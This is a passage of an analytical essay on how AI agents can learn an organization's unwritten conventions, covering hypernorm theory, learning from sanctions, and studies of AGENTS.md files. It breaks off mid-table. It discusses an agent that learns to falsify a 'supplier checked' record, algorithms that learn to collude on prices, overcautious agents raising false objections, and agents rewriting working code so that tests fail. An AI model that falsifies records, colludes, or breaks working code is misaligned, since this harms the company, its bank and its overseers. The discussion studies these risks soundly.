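Scherer objects that Donaldson and Dunfee never justify their list of evidence. They don't explain why there are eleven kinds, how to weigh them, or what to do when religious teaching supports one principle and industry standards another. He also argues that laws, industry standards and religious precepts often reflect the interests of whoever had the power to shape them. A norm could be supported by several of these sources and still be unjust.

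Scherer thinks Donaldson and Dunfee's own cases contradict their claim that identifying hypernorms is "relatively easy and noncontroversial". In one case, workers at a chemical company's Korean plant refused to wear helmets because of local custom. Another concerns Saudi laws and customs that then prohibited women from driving. In each case someone has to decide whether the international standard or the local custom should give way, and Scherer finds that the decisions depend heavily on Donaldson and Dunfee's personal judgment.

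They replied in part that they were agnostic about the ultimate source of hypernorms, and that people could identify hypernorms without settling whether they rest on reason or on history. This is plausible for the clearest cases, since a manager doesn't need a theory of ethics to know that slavery is wrong. Their reply helps much less with the company that keeps women out of executive posts. As Scharding and Warren observe, people all over the world accept a duty to respect human dignity, but they disagree about what it requires in a case like this.

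Dunfee conceded in 2006 that some people who applied the theory had had "nontrivial difficulties in identifying hypernorms". Scherer proposes testing suggested norms in open argument, following the philosopher Jürgen Habermas and other German discourse theorists. In a 2017 reply, Donaldson largely agreed and wrote that he and Dunfee had said too little about how the people affected should take part. Such argument would improve the search for hypernorms, but it wouldn't help a clerk or an agent who has to deal with the box this afternoon.

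Nichols objects that managers already know what hypernorms require. A manager considering a bribe knows that bribery is wrong and worries mainly about whether competitors will pay. Everyone does better if all the firms stay honest, but a firm that stays honest alone may go bankrupt. The clerks may face the same problem with their supplier checks, and reminding them again that false records are wrong won't assure any of them that the others will do their checks. Nichols looks to norms within business communities for that assurance, rather than to hypernorms.

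### Disputes about authenticity and authority

Donaldson and Dunfee's test for authenticity assumes that behaviour and approval go together. Scharding and Warren cite research on what employees believe their employer owes them, which finds that gaps between behaviour and approval are common. One employee felt cheated when managers cut commissions on sales that staff had already made. In such cases the test shows that the norm isn't authentic, but it doesn't help decide what to do next unless a hypernorm settles the matter.

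Scharding and Warren propose filling the gap with a test based on the work of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Under this test, a practice is unethical if at least one person who is involved in it and trying to cooperate has a reason to veto it that the others could understand and share. For example, a clerk could veto practice (d), since anyone can see why a person wouldn't want to certify a check that never took place. Wanting more paid breaks than working hours wouldn't justify a veto, because it serves only the person who wants it. An agent can apply the test without first counting how many clerks approve, but it has to imagine their reasons correctly.

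Approval is hard to measure, even for specialists. *When Are Norms Prescriptive?* (2023) finds that researchers in behavioural ethics sometimes confuse norms about what people do with norms about what they should do, and that this confusion can undermine their results. An agent with some invoices and a few message threads has much less evidence of what people approve of than a researcher with a questionnaire.

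Freeman and Harris (2009) also point out in *Creating Ties That Bind* that Donaldson and Dunfee don't explain how a community's norms become connected to hypernorms. At the company, somebody would have to notice that the box misleads the bank and persuade the others to change the routine.

*No More Lemmings, Please* criticizes, on more basic grounds, the authority that Donaldson and Dunfee give to custom inside the limits. It denies that people have a general moral duty to follow their community's norms. On this account, norms matter because they change the facts that a decision depends on. For example, where business partners customarily exchange gifts, arriving without one may be an insult, and avoiding that insult is the reason to bring one. Similarly, the reason to start a memo with the project code is that the bookkeeper will otherwise lose the memo.

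The two accounts differ when a custom no longer serves its purpose. Suppose the company buys software that finds memos by supplier, and nobody searches for project codes any more. If the staff still approve of the codes and disapprove when they are missing, Donaldson and Dunfee would say that the norm is still binding. Their critic would see little reason to follow it apart from the staff's disapproval. The disagreement matters less for an agent than for an employee with their own views about office routine, because the agent acts for the company, which apparently still wants the codes.

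### Harmless oddities

Someone who favours deference can accept that hypernorms exist and still not want an agent to apply them, because many harmless customs look suspicious to a newcomer. An agent trained on warnings about bribery might object to an ordinary exchange of gifts. It might also report a company for paying a café $480 on the first of every month, when the payment covers the staff's breakfasts.

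Suppose an agent meets 1,000 local practices, of which 10 are seriously harmful. It objects to 9 of those 10, and wrongly objects to only 5% of the harmless ones. It would then make about 50 mistaken objections, so roughly 85% of its objections would be wrong. Staff would soon learn to ignore its objections, including the 9 correct ones.

The usual answer is that limits need to apply only in serious cases. This fits Donaldson and Dunfee's theory, in which hypernorms set a moral minimum and communities decide most of their own business norms. Suppose the agent objects only when it has strong evidence of serious harm, and that this cuts its mistaken objections to 0.5% of the harmless practices, or about 5. Even if it catches only 6 of the 10 harmful practices, more than half of its objections will be right. But it will go along with the other 4. Whether that is acceptable depends on what those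 4 are, and on whether the agent can ask a question instead of either staying silent or refusing.

The agent also can't always tell how serious an act is. Editing a test to hide a fault may do little harm in a program that displays the lunch menu and a great deal in one that pays suppliers, and the agent may not know where the company will use the code. Harm can also build up from acts that look trivial one at a time. If the company has thirty suppliers, practice (d) produces 360 false statements a year. An agent that weighed each tick separately would never object, because no single one seems serious enough.

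## The view that agents should learn conventions by watching how people react

An agent has to learn an organization's customs before it can weigh them. At the forty-person company, the agent can see that nearly all old payment memos start with a project code, but not whether anyone would mind if one didn't. Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, thinks AI systems should learn this much as a new employee does, by noticing how people react when somebody does things differently.

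Hadfield (2025), in *Alignment is social*, criticized efforts to extract people's preferences or values and embed them in AI systems. Hadfield wants these systems to follow a society's shared judgments about which behaviour is acceptable, and thinks static documents such as constitutions are not enough for this.

One reason is that there are too many such judgments to list. *Reading the Room* points out that groups classify almost everything people do, and that permissions are norms just as prohibitions are. A list for the company would have to cover memo codes, approval limits, whom to copy on an email about a late payment, and whether employees may joke with the auditor. Much of the list would be wrong for another company, and some of it would be out of date within months.

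Official rules alone don't determine what a group will accept. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, give the example of speed limits. The sign shows a single number, but whether a driver has done wrong may also depend on visibility and whether children were nearby.

Developers could instead train a model to have good judgment. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that Anthropic's constitution for its models contrasts fixed rules with judgment, and argues that a constitution favouring judgment should in principle cope better with change. An agent with good judgment might well suspect that the company has a preferred memo format and look for it. But it can't work out by judgment alone that the format starts with a project code, because that is a fact about one company.

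### From a reaction to a rule

Proponents want agents to have what they call normative competence, the ability to work out what a group permits from behaviour and sanctions, and to act on what they learn. An agent must detect a sanction, trace it to the behaviour that caused it, and adjust.

Suppose the agent sends the bookkeeper a memo that starts with the invoice number. The bookkeeper usually confirms within an hour but this time doesn't answer, and the next morning a clerk resends the memo with the project code first. Since nobody has complained, the agent has to notice that the silence is unusual, then connect it with the order of the memo rather than the amount, the supplier or the bookkeeper's day off. The clerk's version is a strong hint, because only the order has changed. From then on the agent should put the code first and see whether the confirmations resume.

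An agent that cared only about avoiding sanctions could also learn that nobody reads memos in August and leave out the codes that month. Proponents therefore distinguish competence from normative compliance, or following a group's standards even when nobody would notice a violation. A researcher could measure compliance by counting all the agent's actions that the group would have objected to, including those nobody caught.

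### Why pointless rules can be useful

Some of the rules an agent learns this way will seem to have no purpose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a rule important if following it directly benefits someone else, as with a ban on speeding, and silly if following it directly benefits nobody, as with many dress codes. They don't mean "silly" as a criticism, since people may care deeply about such rules.

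The main example for this view comes from ethnographers who studied the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part of the arrow over a grill, and keep arrows in use warm. On nine foraging trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows and used 9, because they shot most of the game with a shotgun. An AI system that learned only what makes an arrow work might leave out the dark feathers and the smoke. But one man makes his arrows differently, with bright feathers and a length of 2.3 metres instead of the usual 1.4 to 1.7, and the others mock him for it. Their mockery is much better evidence of a rule than anything about the arrows.

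Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think such rules help people find out whether their group enforces its rules. Fraud is rare, so a clerk seldom gets to see whether colleagues would speak up about it, but the clerk can see every week whether they speak up about a missing project code.

To test the idea, they simulated groups of 100 members. In each encounter, one member is the possible victim of a potential rule-breaker and another is a bystander. Some members always punish violations when they are bystanders and others never do, and the potential rule-breaker obeys only in front of a punisher. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 otherwise. If the rule is silly, the victim neither gains nor loses, but still learns which type the bystander is. Ignoring the small loss from showing that one is a punisher, membership is worthwhile if more than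 half of the members are punishers. Members who no longer expect to benefit leave.

Members estimate the share of punishers from what they have seen:

estimated share = α / (α + β)

Here α counts punishers and β counts non-punishers, with starting values that stand for earlier experience. A member who starts with α = 30 and β = 20 expects 60% of the others to be punishers, and after meeting one non-punisher still expects 59%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then made members less certain of their estimates by lowering the starting values to 1.2 and 0.8. The initial estimate is still 60%, but meeting one non-punisher lowers it to 40%, and the member has reason to doubt that the group is worth staying in.

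Silly rules helped members recover from this shock, provided the rules took little effort to uphold. When the true share of punishers was 60% and nine in ten encounters involved a silly rule, about three quarters of groups survived 250 time steps, with about 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members before stabilizing. When the true share was only 40%, so that members were better off leaving, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner. Silly rules therefore helped members learn the true share in both cases. When members were already confident, however, the rules were only a burden, and groups with more of them collapsed more often. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) extends the idea to agents that learn by trial and error.

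The simulations assume that members who punish breaches of silly rules also punish breaches of important ones. This assumption fails at the company, where the finance manager complains about missing project codes while the supplier checks go undone. An agent that took the complaints as a sign of strict controls would be badly wrong about practice (d).

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also warn against treating every enforced rule as equally important. If the agent only has time to check a supplier or look up a project code, it should check the supplier. But Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy...*, doubt that people can reliably tell important rules from silly ones in their own culture, because breaking either kind brings the same punishment. In the supplier example, the agent has evidence besides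 punishment, because it knows from its training what supplier fraud can cost.

Proponents also want agents to help enforce rules, for example by refusing to deal with a firm that ignores court orders. Otherwise, as agents replace people, rule-breakers will meet fewer people who object. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave open whether agents should also enforce silly rules. If the agent took over the bookkeeping and could find any memo without its code, it might never complain about missing codes, and the staff would then lose a regular sign that somebody is paying attention.

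### What someone in this position would do

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) offers a more general account of how people know what is appropriate. It models a person as something like a language model, which acts by continuing patterns it has met before. In effect, the person asks what kind of situation this is, what kind of person they are, and what a person like them does in a situation like this.

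When an agent learns from other people's records, it matters whether the agent itself may do what they did. Suppose the finance manager has released fifty payments of more than $5,000 without asking anyone. This shows what a finance manager does at the company, but it doesn't show that the agent may do the same.

In this theory, people reproduce a convention because of precedent. An agent is following precedent if it would start its own memos with the invoice number after we edited its memory so that all the old memos started that way. A sanction is social information that makes a behaviour less likely in a given context. A behaviour is normative if an established pattern of sanctions supports it. Lewis defined convention partly by people's preferences, but these definitions don't mention preferences.

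That is the main difference from methods that learn preferences. The vase calculation, for instance, explains what people did by a fixed set of wants. Leibo and colleagues think that wants depend on memories, company and circumstances. A method that assumes one unchanging preference can't account for someone who chooses rock music one year and electronic music the next, although the person may have changed their mind.

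Leibo and colleagues also see a reprimand as a message that anyone who hears it can learn from. This differs from reinforcement learning, which trains a system with rewards and penalties, and where a penalty is a number that affects whoever receives it. If a friend remarks that the prime minister behaved inappropriately, the listener learns something about what prime ministers may do, even though the prime minister isn't there to hear it. Similarly, the agent can learn about project codes from a complaint that the finance manager sent to somebody else.

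The two approaches can lead to opposite actions. Suppose every clerk privately dislikes ticking "supplier checked" without checking, but they all correct a newcomer who leaves the box empty. An agent that learned their preferences might leave the box empty, while one that learned what they treat as appropriate would tick it.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) presented an earlier version of the theory in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. They contrasted appropriateness with the usual idea of alignment, in which an agent carries out its principal's intent, and argued that societies work despite their members' conflicting goals because they have ways of managing the conflicts. This view helps with the disagreement between the finance manager and the operations manager over approvals. The agent may find no single intention behind practice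 (b), but it can still observe what each manager lets pass.

The theory doesn't fit an office perfectly, because Leibo and colleagues mainly want to explain norms among strangers. They suggest that theories based on repeated dealings between particular people may be more useful for co-workers. They also distinguish explicit norms, which people can state as rules, from implicit norms, which people absorb through repetition. A language model follows explicit norms through its memory and context, and implicit norms through its weights. When the two conflict, the implicit norms seem to prevail. An agent usually learns a company's conventions through context, so their account implies that it may fall back on its trained habits even after it has understood a correction.

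### Telling a norm from a habit

Bayesian rule induction quantifies how much a reaction should change an agent's beliefs. It works like the vase calculation, except that the agent compares possible rules instead of possible preferences.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, tried this in a simulated world where agents collect apples near a river that slowly gets dirty. Three experienced agents followed five norms, including one that forbade taking apples from another agent's territory and one that required a cleaner to clean the river once it was more than 30% dirty. A newcomer watched them and considered 68 possible norms. It assumed that everybody followed the same norms while otherwise pursuing their own interests. If an agent passed up ripe apples on a neighbour's land, the newcomer took this as evidence of a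 rule, because a purely self-interested agent would have eaten them.

After 300 steps the newcomer had learned 83% of the real norms on average, whereas earlier methods based on trial and error needed millions of steps. But only 32% of the norms it adopted were real. Some of the extra norms overlapped with real ones, and others came from coincidences in what it observed. For example, the cleaner kept the river fairly clean, so the newcomer never saw anyone move when the river was more than 55% dirty, and it concluded that moving then was forbidden. It also often missed a real norm, the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner in apples, probably because the farmer had to chase the cleaner to pay and often failed.

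Nobody sanctioned anyone in this experiment. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan note that a sanction would be both evidence that a norm exists and a reason to follow it. A calculation with invented numbers shows how strong that evidence can be.

Suppose the agent thinks that including the project code is equally likely to be an enforced norm or only a widespread habit. Either way, staff include the code 95% of the time. If somebody leaves it out, the probability that a colleague corrects them is 0.6 if it is a norm and 0.05 if it is a habit, since a fussy colleague might object even without a norm.

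| What the agent sees | Probability if it is a norm | Probability if it is a habit | Odds of norm to habit afterwards | Probability of a norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Twenty memos with a code | 0.36 | 0.36 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| A memo without a code | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| A colleague corrects the sender | 0.6 | 0.05 | 12 to 1 | 92% |

The twenty memos don't change the odds, because they are equally likely under both explanations. The correction is twelve times as likely under the norm as under the habit, so it moves the odds to 12 to 1. In practice, compliance might be higher under a norm. If it were 95% under the norm and 90% under the habit, twenty memos with codes would move the odds to about 3 to 1, which is still much weaker evidence than one correction.

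A missing reaction is evidence too. If somebody leaves out the code and nobody objects, the probability that a norm requires it falls from 50% to 30%. This assumes that the agent would have seen any objection. If staff make nine out of ten corrections in person and the agent sees only written ones, seeing no objection lowers the probability only to 49%.

The agent also has to work out which mistake prompted the correction. Suppose the memo without a code also had the wrong amount, and that a wrong amount alone leads to a correction nine times out of ten. A colleague would then probably have corrected the sender even if codes were not a norm, so the correction raises the probability that they are by less than two percentage points. Current models struggle with parts of this task. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *NormGym* that models could learn from sanctions for their own mistakes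 but made little use of sanctions against others.

Some of the most important rules produce hardly any reactions because nobody breaks them. If everyone at the company phones a supplier before changing its bank details, the agent may never see anyone corrected for skipping the call. It could skip the call itself and be corrected, but by then the money might have gone to a thief, so in such cases it should ask instead.

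### When a group enforces a bad rule

Suppose a new clerk leaves the "supplier checked" box empty because nobody has checked the supplier, and the office manager sends the form back with a note to tick it. With the same numbers as before, it is now 92% likely that ticking the box is an enforced norm. The agent's inference about the company is correct, but the norm it has learned requires staff to falsify records.

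Anagnou and Salge cite a 1992 paper in which Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed that punishment can stabilize almost any behaviour in a group, regardless of its other effects. They also describe pricing algorithms that learned, in a simulated market, to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish any deviation with a temporary price war. An algorithm with excellent normative competence would have learned to overcharge if it had entered this market. Leibo and colleagues accept that shared ideas of what is appropriate can stabilize bad behaviour. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan don't try to settle when an agent should follow a norm it has learned.

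The term "normative competence" can hide this problem because it has another meaning. The MINT Research Lab at Johns Hopkins University uses it for the quality of a model's moral reasoning, such as whether the model identifies what matters and can connect its reasons to a verdict. An agent could be very good at interpreting sanctions but poor at this kind of reasoning.

Proponents answer that reactions from outside the company also count. Courts, banks and auditors impose sanctions, and the wider society decides which matters smaller groups may settle for themselves. In the United States, for example, a religious community may shun members who dress immodestly, but it may not physically abuse children. An agent deciding about the box should therefore consider how an auditor or a court would react to a false record, and either would object. The resulting limits resemble hypernorms, except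 that the agent looks for them in what wider institutions enforce.

The auditor may never find out, so proponents want compliance as well as competence. They draw on Adam Smith, who thought that a moral person imagines how an impartial and well-informed spectator would judge them, and tries to avoid deserving blame even when nobody will blame them. Such a spectator would know that nobody had checked the suppliers.

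Leibo and colleagues likewise deny that "anything goes". They point to widely shared procedures for handling disagreement and to the condemnation of extreme acts such as war crimes. They defend these as practical ways for people with different values to live together, not as timeless truths.

This answer fails when the wider institutions are no better than the local group. In 1950 many American states required racial segregation in schools, local officials enforced it, and the Supreme Court's 1896 decision allowing segregation still stood. An agent that looked to the highest court would have found support for segregation until *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954, though many people had thought it wrong long before then. A proponent could reply that people, not software, should bring about changes like the end of segregation. That may be a good reason for an agent not to campaign against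 a law, but it is a weaker reason for the agent to help enforce it.

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) suggests another way to decide when a rule should apply. It treats rules as stored answers to the question of what the people affected would agree to, so an agent can ask that question again when circumstances change. For instance, a sign reading "emergency vehicles only" may no longer matter once the emergency is over. This approach gives the agent a reason to leave the box empty, because a bank that relies on the company's records would never agree to false ones. But the agent finds that reason by thinking about the bank's interests, and might not find it even after years of watching the staff correct each other.

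## The view that conventions should be written down and reviewed

An agent that learns from people's reactions can follow rules that nobody at the company has read. Suppose it has written notes to itself to start payment memos with the project code and to tick "supplier checked" on every form. Both notes correctly describe what the staff enforce, but the finance manager doesn't know they exist, and so can't object to the second one before the agent acts on it.

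People who favour explicit rules want the company to keep them in a file that staff can read and the agent loads. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026), which describes one such system, gives each rule a number, a scope, a reason, an origin (such as a comment from a human reviewer) and a date. For practice (b), the difference might look like this:

| | The agent's own note | An entry in a reviewed file |
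|---|---|---|
| Rule | Invoices under $500 need no second approval | One approval is enough for an invoice under $500 |
| Scope | Not stated | Approved suppliers only, and never part of a larger bill |
| Reason | Not stated | On small bills a second signature costs more than it saves |
| Origin | Not stated | The finance manager, by email |
| Date | Not stated | 2 March 2026 |

The written entry shows who set the limit, so a designer who dislikes it knows whom to argue with. The entry also gives the reason for the limit, so if fraud on small invoices rises and that reason no longer holds, somebody can propose a change. Deleting the entry removes the rule from every later session, whereas an inferred rule may remain in several notes under different wordings.

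Asking for a written rule can also bring a bad practice into the open. Few managers would put practice (d) in the file under their own name, and the request might prompt the company's first discussion of it.

There is also a practical argument for writing conventions down. OpenAI points out that renaming a field in a program's output can look like tidying up but break other programs that rely on the old name. An experienced reviewer may remember this, but a new contributor or an agent probably won't. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, remark that an agent is a newcomer at the start of every session.

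### What projects write down

Programmers have already written down many conventions for agents. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) is a census of AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md files on the code-sharing site GitHub. It covered 22,854 public projects that, on 16 October 2026, had at least 1,000 stars (a measure of popularity), had been active in the previous 90 days and were written mainly in one of thirteen programming languages. Of these projects, 26.3% had at least one of the two files in their top folder, as did 59.6% of the 89 most popular.

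Zarzycki used language models to split the files into 341,852 statements and classify them. The main figures come from a sample of 992 projects, weighted to represent all projects with instructions. Of these projects, 98.2% had at least one rule, and the median length of their instructions was 818 words. On average, about half of the statements were rules, and the rest described the project or pointed to commands and documents.

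The most common subjects for rules were code conventions (74.4% of projects), building and delivering the software (72.6%) and the agent's own workflow (67.3%), followed by documentation and testing. This ranking is rough, because when Zarzycki classified 60 statements by hand, the models had chosen the same subject area for at most half of them. The models matched Zarzycki's judgment of whether a statement was a rule or a description 82–83% of the time.

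Some of these rules are clearly local conventions. Among files with rules about commit messages (the short notes that programmers attach to each change), 7.4% forbid crediting an AI for its work and 3.5% require it. An agent can't work out from general good sense which rule applies in its project, but it can learn this from one written line.

Most of the directives in the files (74.0%) give no reason, and only 10.8% of projects cite an incident or other evidence for any of their rules. This weakens the case for writing rules down, since a reader can't easily tell when an unexplained rule no longer serves its purpose. Many projects also omit important practices. Fewer than one in ten of the files with rules on writing tests address skipping, weakening or deleting tests, so most leave practice (c) to the agent's judgement.

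### Whether the files help

*A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) compared projects that had adopted coding agents by how much guidance they had written for the agents. Agents sped up development with or without guidance, but almost all the loss in code quality occurred in projects that had none. This suggests that written guidance helps, though teams that write rules down may also be more careful in other ways. Two experiments avoided that problem by giving agents the same tasks with and without a guidance file.

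*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, February 2026) tested four combinations of agent and model: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2 and with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder. It used 300 tasks from popular Python projects that had no instruction file, and 138 from twelve less familiar projects whose developers had written one. An agent succeeded if its code passed all the tests for the task.

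Files that the models generated lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the first set and 2% on the second, and files that developers wrote raised it by 2.4%, but none of these changes was statistically significant. The generated files also raised the cost of running the agents by 20% and 23%, and the developers' files raised it by up to 19%.

The agents did act on the files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python software, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. With a file, they also ran more tests and read more of the project, which explains much of the extra cost. But overviews of the project didn't help them find the files relevant to a task sooner.

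The second experiment, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026), followed in July. Claude Code (with Sonnet 4.6) was given 15 tasks and Codex (with GPT-5.5) 17, all from three Python projects. Each agent attempted each of its tasks three times under each of three conditions: with no guidance, with the whole AGENTS.md file in its input, and with a set of reference pages it could choose to consult. After three failed evaluations, 288 runs remained.

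| Guidance | Claude Code: runs passed | Codex: runs passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Whole file in the input | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Reference pages | 55.6% | 52.9% |

These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but the study could easily have missed a real effect. Khatri calculated that an experiment of this size would detect a true difference of 30 percentage points only 57% of the time. Detecting a 10-point difference reliably would take roughly 120 to 200 tasks. The results make a very large benefit unlikely but don't rule out a useful one. The 2.4% gain from developers' files in the February study is likewise consistent with either no effect or a small benefit.

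Khatri also examined runs that had nearly passed, and found that the agents had failed mostly because they lacked programming skill. In one task, the program had to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent made it retry after a failure instead. No fact in the project's file would have corrected that. Two of the near misses still failed with both agents when rerun with the real file.

### Following instructions and solving tasks

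Both experiments measured whether the code worked, but most local conventions exist for other reasons. At the forty-person company, a supplier gets paid whether the memo starts with the project code or the invoice number. A study that counted successful payments would find that the rule about memos had no effect, even if the agent always obeyed it and saved the bookkeeper hours of searching. A null result on task success shows that a file doesn't make an agent much more capable, but it is little evidence about whether the agent fits in better with the people it works for.

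In one of Khatri's projects, the file warned that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set 3.67 times per attempt without the file and 2.44 times with it. There were too few tasks to be sure of the effect, and the agent didn't pass more of them with the file, but fewer full runs would have shortened the wait for a colleague who needed the computer.

Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, tested whether agents follow written instructions in ordinary work. They wrote small programs, with a language model's help, to check 2,053 instructions against changes that agents had made. Agents followed 54.4% of the instructions every time, 37.3% never, and the remaining 8.3% some of the time. These figures are approximate, because half of the instructions came up in three changes or fewer, and about three in ten of the checking programs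 in a sample the researchers inspected were faulty.

This is less encouraging than the findings of *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, which looked mainly at whether agents used the tools that a file named. Naming a tool is about as clear as an instruction gets. Voria and colleagues found that agents followed rules about the details of code more often than rules about testing, so a manager who sees the agent follow the memo rule can't assume that it also follows the approval rule.

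*Decision Context* (2026) reports that agents comply more often with remembered guidance when it is worded as a directive. Voria and colleagues suggest, more tentatively, that teams build rules a machine can check into their tools. The company could have its payment form reject any memo without a project code, so that it wouldn't have to rely on the agent to follow the rule.

### What resists being written down

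The oldest objection to this approach is that people can't write down much of what they know. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called such knowledge tacit, and observed in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". People recognise a friend's face in a crowd without being able to say how. The finance manager may sense that an invoice is odd before finding anything wrong with it, and a rule such as "query odd invoices" would pass on none of that skill.

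The same is true of software. Ghimire and Damian cite the computer scientist Peter Naur, who argued that programmers have a "theory" of their program that no document can fully record. New colleagues learn it over weeks of reading and conversation.

The objection is strong against replacing experience with a handbook, but it applies less to conventions. A convention is arbitrary, so there is often little to understand beyond the rule itself. The instruction "Start the memo with the project code" leaves out almost nothing. People could state much of the office knowledge that looks tacit, but they have never had a reason to. In OpenAI's example, the experienced reviewer could have explained the rule against renaming the field in a sentence.

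When a practice is hard to describe, the file can point the agent to examples or to a person who knows it. *From Correctness to Collaboration* (2025), a study of the instructions programmers give to coding agents, quotes one that puts matching the patterns in the surrounding code ahead of following any general style guide. This rule establishes which source has priority and leaves the details to the existing code. A similar line in the company's file might tell the agent to show unusual invoices to the finance manager, who has the skill to handle them that the file can't supply.

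### When the file and the practice disagree

Files also go out of date. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a figure that 73.8% of AI configuration files in 441 company repositories never changed after they were first saved. The popular public projects in Zarzycki's census maintained their files better, and 81.8% had edited their instructions at least once.

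Xu and Wu tested what agents do with an outdated file. They built 40 small Python projects in which the file specified one convention and all the existing code used another. For example, the file might require printing messages on the screen while the existing code recorded them in a log. Claude Code (with Sonnet 5.5) and Codex (with GPT-6 Sol) added a feature to each project. The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex rewrote working code to match the file, and in 17 of those the project's tests then failed.

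Xu and Wu's explanation is that the model receives the file as an instruction and the code as tool output, which developers train models to rank below instructions. OpenAI's chain of command has the same ordering. This ordering protects agents from malicious text in files and web pages, but it also gives an old sentence in the file more authority than everything the team has done since.

Adding one sentence to the user's instructions largely fixed the problem. The sentence told the agent to follow the existing code whenever code and documentation disagreed, and to report each disagreement. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and Codex stopped rewriting old code.

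The fix worked because the file was wrong in every disagreement. An agent that put practice ahead of documents would cope well if the finance manager lowered the approval limit and nobody edited the file. But it would also stop checking suppliers, because the staff skip the checks the handbook requires. Reporting the disagreement is useful in both cases, since somebody at the company can then decide whether to change the document or the practice.

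Some rules don't match practice even when they are first written. Ghimire and Damian examined 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which other parts or outside libraries. They confirmed that code already broke 33 of them (18%) when the rule first appeared, and nearly all stayed broken. One file of instructions for agents prohibited a library in business code that already used it in 107 places. By contrast, the researchers estimated that only 2.2% of the files' statements about where to find things were wrong.

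In the cases Ghimire and Damian inspected, the teams seemed to be describing the program they wanted. A few teams made this clear in their files, for instance by explaining that they were removing a library, but most didn't. A human newcomer who noticed the mismatch would ask a colleague. Ghimire and Damian recommend that teams mark such rules as goals and list the present exceptions. The company could write in its handbook that it aims to require two approvals on all invoices next year and that one is enough for small bills until then.

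### Letting the agent propose and a person approve

Busy staff rarely stop to write rules, and an agent that watches them all day is well placed to draft some. As a compromise, the agent could propose each rule and a person could approve it before it takes effect. Tools such as RepoNorm, which extracts rules from a project automatically, could also supply drafts.

*memorywire* (2026) describes the basic review step. When an agent proposes a memory, the system shows a human reviewer how it would change what is already stored, and saves it only if the reviewer agrees. If the agent proposed a general rule based on the printer's $320 bill, the finance manager could reject it as too broad, or limit it to the printer, before the agent paid anyone else that way.

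The reviewer needs to know where the proposal came from. *TellOnce* (2026) stores each rule with its scope, conditions, exceptions and the feedback behind it, and requires the user's own words to support each update. It also separates temporary exceptions from lasting changes, much as OpenAI's Model Spec does.

*Agent Gym* (2026) adds safeguards for the whole collection of rules. It backs them up before every change, so that staff can undo it, and checks each new rule for conflicts with the old ones. It also suggests that some rules may need a second approval from an administrator or senior manager, which matters at the company because the design team might approve a rule that lets freelancers split their bills. After the agent has acted, *MemoSync* (2026) shows which remembered items changed the agent's behaviour and which ones the agent violated, so a reviewer can see whether an approved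 rule is having any effect.

Approved rules can still pile up. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* describes a system, used on a platform of more than 35 services, that turns every accepted review comment about a general kind of mistake into a new rule. verl-omni's *Editing Agent Instructions* is stricter. It keeps the project's main instruction file under 200 lines, tells contributors to test first whether agents already behave correctly without the rule, and prefers a code fix for a single incident. *Decision Context* gives another reason to add fewer rules: a rule that comes up in a case it doesn't fit can make an agent do worse than it would with no memory.

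The arrangement works only if somebody reads the proposals. If the agent sends the finance manager twenty a week, approving them may become a habit, like ticking "supplier checked". A manager who is content with practice (d) could also approve a rule that tells the agent to tick the box. The file would then contain a bad rule, but an auditor could find it, with the manager's name and the date beside it.

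## Whether agents can work out unwritten conventions

An agent has to work out a rule before it can propose it to the finance manager for approval. Current models are unreliable at this when they have to learn from the people around them. They do somewhat better when software makes them search an organization's records for exceptions, but they still miss most of what they should find.

### Two hundred steps in a café

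In NormGym, a test built by Li and colleagues, a model controls a newcomer in a simulated public place, such as a café or a library, laid out as a grid. The newcomer has two errands, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. The room holds six to ten agents, and simple scripts control all but the newcomer. One hidden norm applies throughout the room, and the researchers made it arbitrary so that no model could know it from training.

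An agent that breaks the norm is marked for one step with a red cross that everyone can see. At least one of the scripted agents ignores the norm, so there are always some violations to watch. The newcomer spends 200 steps in the café, and at each step it writes down what it thinks the norm is and how confident it is. It then carries its last stated belief into six new trials, three in the café and three in a place it hasn't visited. In these trials the shortest route always breaks the norm, so a newcomer can't comply by luck.

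Li and colleagues count a trial as a joint success if the newcomer finishes both errands without a single violation. In the café trials, the three strongest models scored as follows:

| Kind of norm | Example | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
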